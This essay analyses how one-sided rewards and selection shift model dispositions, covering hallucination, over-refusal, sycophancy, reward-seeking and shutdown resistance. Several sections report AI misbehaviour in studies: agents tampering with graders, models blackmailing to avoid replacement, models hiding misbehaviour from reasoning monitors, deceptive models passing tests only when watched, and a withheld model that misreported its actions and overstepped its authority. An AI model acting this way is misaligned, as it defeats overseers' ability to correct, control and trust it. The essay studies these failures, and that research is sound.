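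*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep producing *hallucinations*, which are plausible false statements, because tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, guessing scores better on average whenever the model has any chance of being right. Of the ten influential tests the paper examines, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit.

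Their proposed remedy is to score the other tail too, by taking points off for wrong answers and telling the model how many. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a guess earns

a − (1 − a) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if a is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. Some school examinations have used penalties like this to discourage guessing.

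OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the same research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini ranks slightly ahead by number of right answers. If each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4. But the table doesn't establish that scoring caused the difference, because gpt-5-thinking-mini is newer and the models differ in more than how OpenAI rewarded their answers.

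### What happens when only the reward changes

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train the same models with two different rewards. The two-way reward was +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, including "I don't know". The three-way reward was +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. They tested two models on four sets of factual questions. The table gives the averages when the models had to answer from memory.

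| Model and training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before this training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Two-way reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, before this training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The two-way reward almost eliminated "I don't know". Both models gave more right answers, but their wrong answers also rose by about ten percentage points. When the models had retrieved documents, the two-way reward again reduced "I don't know" to 2% or less, but wrong answers rose only for Qwen and fell for Llama, which evidently used the documents well.

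The covariance of reward with readiness to answer shows why the decline goes all the way to zero. If a model says "I don't know" to a question in a share u of its replies, the covariance is

u(1 − u) × (average reward for answering − reward for "I don't know")

Under the two-way reward, an answer that is right with probability a earns 2a − 1 on average, and "I don't know" earns −1. Answering therefore earns 2a more on average, so training favors it whenever the model has any chance of being right. This selection never reverses, and it ends only when there are no more admissions of ignorance to remove. If the model never gets a question right, its wrong answers and admissions earn the same reward, so that question has no direct effect. The model can still become more likely to answer it, because training on other questions changes the same weights.

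Under the three-way reward the difference is 2a − 1, so selection favours answering when the model is more likely right than wrong, and favours "I don't know" otherwise. Wei and colleagues saw both effects during training. The share of "I don't know" replies rose in groups of sampled replies that contained only wrong answers and "I don't know", and fell in groups that also contained a right answer.

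Scoring the other tail therefore corrected the guessing, but it also reduced the number of right answers. Compared with the two-way reward, the three-way reward cut wrong answers by about 58 percentage points for Qwen and 43 for Llama, and right answers by about 10 and 6. The two-way version of Qwen answered about 68 more questions in every hundred than the three-way version. If both versions of a model know the same facts, Qwen got only about 10 of those 68 extra answers right, and Llama got about 6 of 48. Most users would rather do without answers that are wrong about six times out of seven, but someone who can easily check each answer might want them.

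Training can also push a model too far the other way. Wei and colleagues trained Qwen with an older method, which teaches a model to answer "I don't know" to questions it has failed 256 times in a row. Qwen then gave that answer to 79% of the test questions and got fewer than 10% right, less than half its original score.

Other experiments found shifts in the same direction. *KARL* (2026) reports that a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else improved accuracy on factual questions but entirely suppressed admissions of ignorance. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" and found that this directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. The formula above shows why. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an admission of ignorance r, answering is worthwhile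 only when a is above (1 + r)/2, so raising r from 0 to 0.5 raises the threshold from 50% to 75%. In the experiments, moderate rewards reduced wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

### Penalising only the wrong answers

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that is one-sided in the opposite direction, giving 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for either a right answer or an admission of uncertainty. A model could earn the full reward by never answering, so we might expect it to say "I don't know" to every question.

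In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, the model Qwen3-8B rarely admitted uncertainty before training. Afterwards, it declined to answer 55.2% of the questions on the PopQA test and 27.5% on GPQA. The paper explains that the smallest change in behaviour that earns the full reward is to keep the answers the model is sure of and express uncertainty about the rest.

This is close to ideal one-tail selection. In a hypothetical example, a model's replies to a question are 60% right, 35% wrong and 5% "I don't know". If training removes the wrong replies and the others keep their relative frequencies, 92% of the remaining replies are right and 8% are "I don't know". On a harder question, where 2% are right, 96% are wrong and 2% are "I don't know", removing the wrong replies leaves half right and half "I don't know". The model ends up admitting ignorance mostly when it doesn't know the answer, although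 nothing in the reward specifies when it should.

The result depends on training that adjusts the model's answers to each question separately and keeps it close to the original model. Updates to shared weights could easily make the model say "I don't know" to questions it would have got right, because that response fits any question, whereas a right answer fits only one. Nothing in this reward would discourage that, but the three-way reward does, because it scores a right answer higher than "I don't know".

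### How much of the guessing does scoring explain?

These experiments show that a reward which scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer can make a model guess more. Kalai and colleagues claim more broadly that such scoring explains why hallucinations persist in the models people use. This would also require developers to choose training methods and rewards that raise their models' scores on the popular tests. That is plausible, since companies advertise those scores, but the explanation was made after the fact, and nobody has tested it by running one company's development process twice with different tests.

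Scoring can't be the whole explanation either. Wei and colleagues' models got more than half the questions wrong before they were trained with the two-way reward, although their developers had already put them through earlier training. Kalai and colleagues themselves trace the original errors to *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a model that has learned the statistics of its training text well must make mistakes about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Pretraining thus produces wrong answers, which later scoring selects for or against.

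### Penalties for harm and refusals of harmless requests

Safety training can have the opposite fault. Suppose the trait is a model's readiness to do what users ask, and the reward penalises harmful answers and ignores everything else. A model at the high end loses reward for helping with dangerous requests, but one at the low end loses nothing for refusing harmless ones. Refusing is the safer choice whenever an answer might count as harmful, so the average should move towards refusal, just as it moves towards guessing when only silence is penalised.

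Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe excessive refusal as a known result of pushing too hard on harmlessness. At OpenAI, they tested a method that scores both tails. Each response gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

A refusal can still earn some credit if it includes a reason and a useful alternative. In an invented example of how the product works, a user asks how burglars get past a certain kind of lock.

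| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Penalty for harm only (s) | Product (h × s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| General overview, with advice on better locks | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Step-by-step instructions | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A penalty for harm alone is the same for the refusal and the overview. The product favours the overview over both the refusal and the full answer, so it acts as stabilising selection on how much detail the model gives. For a harmless request, even a full answer is safe, so the product favours the full answer.

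Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. The older method taught the model to decide whether to comply or refuse and rewarded it for refusing correctly. The newer method, called *safe-completion*, rewarded the model according to the product of its helpfulness and safety scores. The researchers tested both versions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts drawn from real ChatGPT use, and another model graded the responses. The safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous requests, which could serve good or bad purposes, and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones. Its safe responses were slightly more helpful on harmless and ambiguous requests. On malicious requests, they scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

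Human reviewers who compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour gave similar results. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87% for the older method, and clearly unsafe responses fell by a third. Scoring helpfulness as well as harm therefore evidently did not make the model less safe. The reviewers found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the older method's response more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied.

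These figures don't measure how much excessive refusal a penalty for harm alone would cause, because neither version had a purely one-sided reward. The older method rewarded only correct refusals, so it also penalised some unnecessary ones. Most of the gain in helpfulness was on malicious requests, where the model still withheld what the user wanted but offered advice or alternatives instead of a bare refusal. That gain doesn't show that the model refused fewer harmless requests, though the small gain on harmless requests is consistent with fewer refusals.

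The older method made mistakes at both ends of the trait. OpenAI's model o3, which was trained to comply or refuse, gave full instructions for setting off a pyrotechnic charge when the request was worded like an engineering problem, but refused when a user asked for the same information more bluntly. Its successor GPT-5, trained with safe-completion, declined to give the details in the first case and suggested safer ways to get help. Yuan and colleagues also found GPT-5 safer and more helpful than o3 in general, but the two differ in many other ways, so the pair of models that differed only in safety training is better evidence.

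Developers still use one-sided scores to evaluate models. In OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.4 Thinking, the primary measure on a set of difficult prompts is whether the model avoided producing disallowed output. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Because this is a test rather than a training reward, it can affect a model only if developers use the results to decide what to train or release. The same is true of the tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

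A developer could measure the effect on refusals directly by adding a third version, trained on the safety score alone, to Yuan and colleagues' comparison and counting how often each version refuses plainly harmless requests. If one-sided scoring affects refusals as it does guessing, the third version should refuse far more of these requests, and the version trained on the product of the scores should answer most of those the third version refuses.

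## What the argument supports about the dispositions of trained systems

A model that guesses because its reward gives no credit for "I don't know" has changed how it answers questions much like the ones it trained on. Some writers use similar reasoning to predict *dispositions*, meaning tendencies that a system carries into situations its training never included. Examples are a tendency to agree with its user or to resist being switched off. In steps, the reasoning is:

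1. AI systems, or the outputs of one system, differ in some disposition.
2. Developers, users or a training program penalise those that are low in it and do nothing to those that are high.
3. Those that remain are therefore higher in the disposition on average.
4. Later systems or outputs take after those that remain.
5. The penalties continue, so the disposition keeps rising.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 by arithmetic. Steps 4 and 5 need evidence about how later systems come to resemble earlier ones and what else affects the later systems.

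### Competition between AI systems

The best-known version concerns competition between whole systems. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet the conditions for evolution by natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and differences in fitness (*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, 2023). He expects companies to use many different systems, new systems to copy old ones, imitate them, or reuse their designs and training data, and some systems to sell better than others.

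Hendrycks's example of self-preservation is close to one-tail selection. If one AI is simple to deactivate and another is so embedded in daily operations that deactivating it is a nuisance, people are much more likely to deactivate the first, so the second persists. The second need not want to survive, although Hendrycks thinks a capable system might also persuade its operators that an easy off-switch makes it less reliable. By similar reasoning, he argues that an agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it will do better whenever breaking the law brings an advantage.

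Hendrycks uses the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The deep-learning systems that replaced such programs perform better but are much harder to understand. Developers gave up a safety property for performance, but that isn't evidence that systems are getting harder to switch off. Hendrycks supports that claim only with an argument about the future, without measurements.

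To fill in what the example with two AIs leaves open, suppose firms run 100 systems, half of them easy to switch off and half hard. In one year the firms try to get rid of ten of each kind. They remove all ten of the easy ones but only five of the hard ones, which leaves 40 easy and 45 hard. The hard kind's share has risen from 50% to 53%. If the firms then copy every remaining system equally often, the next generation keeps that share, and it rises again the following year.

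But a system that is hard to remove won't necessarily have successors that are hard to remove. In Hendrycks's example, the system is hard to remove because of its place in the firm's daily operations. That is a fact about the firm, much as good pasture was a fact about a horse's upbringing. If a hospital has built its records around one system, replacing it is hard whatever dispositions the system has, but a copy that goes to another hospital starts without that protection. The difficulty is heritable only if it comes from the model itself, for instance from a habit of making itself indispensable.

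Buyers can also cancel the effect. If they order 11% fewer copies of each hard-to-remove system than of each easy one, the 45 hard ones leave about as many successors as the 40 easy ones, and the share of hard-to-remove systems returns to 50%.

### Breeders with foresight

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on the fact that people choose which AIs to build and buy. They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more towards ends they foresee. They compare AI development to domestication, because people can select AIs for docility and obedience, and they argue that even a fiercely competitive market need not favour selfish ones.

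In *Why AI is not about to go feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry grants that Darwinian selection is a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and that it works as well in computers as in living things. He is less confident in a rival argument, *instrumental convergence*, which holds that any sufficiently intelligent system will protect itself because staying switched on helps with almost any goal.

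Domestication is a good reply to Hendrycks where buyers want obedient systems and can tell which ones are obedient. Obedience then covaries positively with number of copies, so selection favors it, contrary to his prediction. He would answer that a product also spreads by only appearing useful. A dog breeder sees most of what a dog does, but a firm using thousands of copies of an AI sees a small part of what they do and can select only on that part. So the disagreement is largely about how well buyers can observe a disposition, which will differ from one disposition to another.

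### One behaviour, several motives

Even a developer who could read every output would not see why the model produced it. This is the starting point of the *behavioral selection model*, a way of predicting AI motives that one of its authors explains in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. The model concerns "cognitive patterns", meaning whatever inside a system drives its choices. It asks which patterns would take actions in training that lead to their own influence once the system is in use, and it gives three main answers:

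- *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or selection itself, for its own sake.
- *Schemers* have some other long-term goal. They behave as training requires because that will later give them the power to pursue it.
- *Kludges* are bundles of narrower aims that happened to earn reward, such as passing particular software tests or saying what users like to hear.

In the ideal case, all three behave identically during training. If two motives give every output the same probability, they earn the same average reward, so the covariance between reward and motive is zero. Selection cannot favour either motive, however severe it is. A penalty can remove a motive only if the motive affects the outputs that the program scores.

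The motives may lead to very different behaviour later. A schemer might disable oversight once it has the chance. A capable fitness-seeker might find new ways to get a high score, including some its developers never imagined. A kludge is unlikely to pursue any strategy very different from what earned reward in training.

Reward doesn't determine which of these dispositions training produces, so something else must. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests a single goal that applies everywhere may have an advantage over a bundle of habits, because training reinforces it in more situations. Schemers also have to work out that earning reward serves their long-term goal. Training doesn't require that step, so the step might fade and leave a fitness-seeker. These are reasonable guesses about how networks learn, but the essay calls it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. A bigger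 gap is that the behavioral selection model leaves out how a system's motives might change when it reflects on them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* concedes this and says it could matter more than anything the model includes.

### Does rewarding a model make it want reward?

Every argument that infers a model's motives from its rewards faces the objection that reward only adjusts the model's weights. If a cleaning robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, the update strengthens whatever computations led it to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The update strengthens thoughts about reward only if the robot had such thoughts and they contributed to the action.

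Selection for a result also doesn't generally produce a system that aims at that result. Natural selection favours animals that leave many descendants, but animals pursue food, mates and safety. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanied reward in training. If a system was rewarded for tidying things into a bin, and the bin was always blue, the reward favoured approaching blue objects as much as tidying up.

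This objection is right about motives, since training a system with reward doesn't show that the system loves reward, but it doesn't affect the conclusion that scored behaviour shifts. It is also weaker for language models than for robots that start with no prior training. A language model learns about rewards and graders from text before training by reward begins, so thoughts about pleasing a grader can be among the variations that training selects from. A network trained by a simple rule might also learn to plan towards goals of its own, and reward could be one of them. Only experiments can show whether either happens.

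In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to test whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader wants. A model told the grader's preferences in a prompt might suspect a test, so they changed its beliefs through training. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. A second copy read documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

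They did this with two *checkpoints* (saved versions) from the training of OpenAI's o3. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A wider set of 14 coding tests gave a similar result for harmless matters of style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. The tendency to side with the grader generally rose during training, while choices between two other parties changed comparatively little. In a different model, gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 33 percentage points, compared with 86 in a version that had learned to cheat on tests.

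These results are strong evidence that training by reward can make a model more responsive to its grader, at least in one training run and on some tasks. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so they differ from the model that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues count any reliance on the grader's wishes as reward-seeking, whatever the motive. Their test therefore can't distinguish a fitness-seeker from a schemer, and it doesn't show that a model values the reward number for its own sake. The objection still applies to that last claim, but it no longer gives much reason to expect that trained models will ignore their graders.

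Agents have also taken an interest in graders when no invented documents were involved. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation in the summer of 2026 from which about 700 agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. An independent investigation found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Brennan and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish how the agents came to behave that way.

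### Agreeableness

A model varies in how readily it agrees with the user, and may accept a mistaken claim in one reply but correct the same claim in another. Whether agreement earns more reward depends on who scores the replies. Hendrycks points out that human raters reward what they think is right, so they also reward false statements that match their own beliefs.

Suppose, as an invented example, that users state an opinion in 100 prompts and are right in 70. Raters notice 20 of the 30 mistaken opinions and believe the other 10 themselves. A reply earns reward if the rater thinks it is correct.

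| Policy | Prompts where the model agrees | Prompts that earn reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agree when the user is right | 70 | 90 |
| Always agree | 100 | 80 |
| Agree when the rater also would | 80 | 100 |

If the model can tell these cases apart, training favours the last policy. Agreement rises from the honest model's 70% to 80% and stops there. Raters penalise agreement with the mistakes they notice, so this isn't one-tail selection. The shift is limited by the number of mistakes that raters and users share, so better-informed raters would reduce it. A model that can't tell right opinions from wrong ones scores 80 by always agreeing and 20 by always disagreeing, so it learns to agree with everything, much as the small arithmetic model learned to copy hints.

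Tone may behave differently from factual agreement. Developers often train on human comparisons between answers, which act as a relative cut-off. If two replies are equally correct and the rater slightly prefers the warmer one, that reply wins however warm both are. Selection for warmth then continues until raters find it irritating or a KL penalty stops the model from moving further from its starting point.

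Generalisation is harder to judge. The arithmetic models kept copying hints when every hint was wrong, so the habit carried over to new questions of the same kind. It doesn't follow that they would also praise a bad poem or give up a correct answer because a user insisted. Those are separate behaviours that may not change together, and calling them all "agreeableness" assumes that they do.

### Resistance to being switched off

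If none of a model's outputs in training have anything to do with shutdown, as when it only solves maths problems, the outputs don't vary in how much they resist shutdown, so the covariance between resistance and reward is zero. Reward can select directly for resistance only if somebody can interrupt the model during training.

Long tasks provide such training. Suppose that an instruction to stop arrives during 5% of tasks, that an agent which ignores it finishes and earns 1, and that an agent which obeys earns 0. If the model ignores the instruction in a share u of these cases, the covariance between resistance and reward, averaged over all tasks, is

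0.05 × u(1 − u)

The covariance between resistance and reward is positive whenever the model sometimes obeys and sometimes doesn't, so resistance should rise until the model never stops. Selection here is one-tailed, since the model loses reward by stopping but not by carrying on. But this result depends on how the training program scores an interrupted task. If developers leave those tasks out of training, or give full reward for stopping, the covariance is zero. If they also penalise the model for carrying on, selection favours obedience. Either way the cut-off is fixed, so once the model always stops when told to in training, there are no refusals left to penalise, and its behaviour in other circumstances can stay as it was.

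*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) examines what the model does in those other circumstances. Many different goals fit the same training rewards. The paper assumes that the trained agent has learned one of them and proves that, in a new situation where it can choose whether to shut down, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown. To see why in a simplified case, suppose the agent can reach nine different outcomes by staying on and one by shutting down, and that training has left open how it ranks the ten. If each is equally likely to be its favourite, there is only a one in ten chance that it prefers shutdown.

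This prediction follows from what training left undetermined, so showing that reward never favoured resistance would not refute it. Its weak point is the assumption that the agent has a goal which ranks outcomes it has never met. A schemer or a fitness-seeker might have such a goal, but a kludge may have no preference about shutdown and simply do what it did in the most similar training task. The one-in-ten figure also assumes that training doesn't cover shutdown, and developers can change that by adding shutdown to the training tasks.

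Brennan and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study in which models in simulated deployments resorted to blackmail when something threatened their goals or continued operation. The study shows that resistance to being replaced or stopped exists and can vary, which is the first requirement for selection. It doesn't show that reward produced this resistance, since a model may have picked it up from the stories and arguments in its pretraining text. Brennan and colleagues also cite research in which models that had learned to exploit coding tests went on to misbehave in unrelated safety tasks. Resistance could therefore also rise as a by-product of selection for something else, and developers who checked only how they scored interruptions would miss it.

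The one-tail argument gives moderate support to the prediction that agreement with users will rise to a limited extent wherever raters make the same mistakes as users. It gives much weaker support to the prediction that resistance to shutdown will rise generally, because that prediction depends on either a particular way of scoring interrupted tasks or assumptions about goals that are unrelated to one-tail selection.

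### When a developer withholds a model

Developers also select between whole models by testing them and withholding those that fail. OpenAI did so on 28 September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a New York Times report that also attributes the decision to safety standards. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which relays a Reuters report, adds that the model had improved in other ways, including being less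 prone to avoid tasks.

Withholding the worst-behaved model raises the average among the models that people can use. Whether it changes later models depends on how many of them are built from the withheld model. Suppose three models stay within their authority in 90%, 85% and 65% of tests, an average of 80%. If the developer withholds the worst, the released models average 87.5%. But if the developer then builds one successor from each of the three, and each successor behaves like the model it was built from, the next generation averages 80% again. If the withheld model is also the most capable, the developer may well build two successors from it and one from the best-behaved model, which would lower the average to about 73%.

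24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI plans to use Astra's *base model*, the model that pretraining produces before any further training, for future GPT-6 models. If Astra learned to overstep its authority in the later training, OpenAI can change that training and start again from the same base. If the tendency was already in the base model, the later models will start with it too.

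So withholding Astra doesn't by itself make later models more honest. A failed test is more likely to do so by prompting developers to change how they train. That is more like a breeder improving the feed than culling animals, and it can work even if many later models are derived from the failed one.

It can also go wrong, because developers can only correct the faults that their tests reveal. Suppose that 20 of 100 candidate models have a tendency to deceive. Tests reveal it in 15 of them, but the other five behave well whenever someone is testing them. Withholding the 15 cuts the share of deceptive models from 20% to about 6%, which is a large benefit. Repeating the test removes none of the remaining five, because they all pass it.

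Training against the test results could be worse than withholding models, since it can turn a visible fault into a hidden one. Brennan and colleagues cite an experiment that penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under enough pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Redwood Research warns that training away the fitness-seekers that developers notice may leave ones that are harder to notice.

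### Dispositions that copies inherit

*Alignment by Socialization* treats copies of an AI agent as a population. An agent chooses between finishing its task and following a rule of conduct, and its copies inherit the balance it has learned between the two. In each generation, the environment rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Agents that took the rewarded action leave a fixed number of copies, and the rest leave none.

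Suppose the environment rewards the task action in 80% of generations and conduct in 20%. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, but a *lineage*, or family of copies, that always does so dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. If a share x of the copies choose the task and each successful copy leaves two, the lineage grows in the long run by an average factor of

2 × x^0.8 × (1 − x)^0.2

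per generation. This is greatest at x = 0.8, where the lineage grows by about 21% a generation. At x = 0.99 it shrinks by about 21%, even though an individual copy then earns reward more often (79% of the time instead of 68%). Selection moves the lineages towards a mixture and keeps them there, although in four generations out of five it removes only the copies that followed the rule. An observer who happened to watch during those generations would expect conduct to disappear.

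If the environment never rewards conduct, it does disappear. Brennan and colleagues therefore ask what happens when an agent that has learned good conduct from people goes on to train in a "sandbox" that rewards only finished tasks. Their agent learns by counting how often the environment has rewarded each action. Suppose its record stands at 90 for conduct and 10 for the task, so that it chooses conduct 90% of the time. After m rounds in the sandbox, the probability of conduct is

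90/(100 + m)

This falls to one half after 80 rounds. An agent with ten times as much experience, and a record of 900 to 100, would need 800 rounds, so longer experience gives proportionally more protection. But the first agent's rate of violations rises from 10% to 25% in 20 rounds, long before conduct stops being its usual choice.

If the agent remembers only its last 100 rounds, 45 rounds in the sandbox are enough to bring its conduct below one half, however much experience it had before. A model that learns good conduct first and then goes through long training for task success may therefore keep less of that conduct than early tests would lead developers to expect.

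A built-in prohibition avoids the problem because later experience can't undo it. It is the better choice when a single violation could end a deployment, but if the prohibition is mistaken, later experience can't correct it.

The model assumes perfect inheritance, which is fair for exact copies of an AI. Its account of selection is less realistic, because copies of a language model that make a mistake don't usually disappear while the others multiply. A company that finds a serious fault is more likely to retrain or withdraw all the copies together. Brennan and colleagues also tested their ideas on small neural networks, where both the training target and memory affected how well conduct lasted. They acknowledge that these results don't establish that the same mechanisms govern the language models people use.
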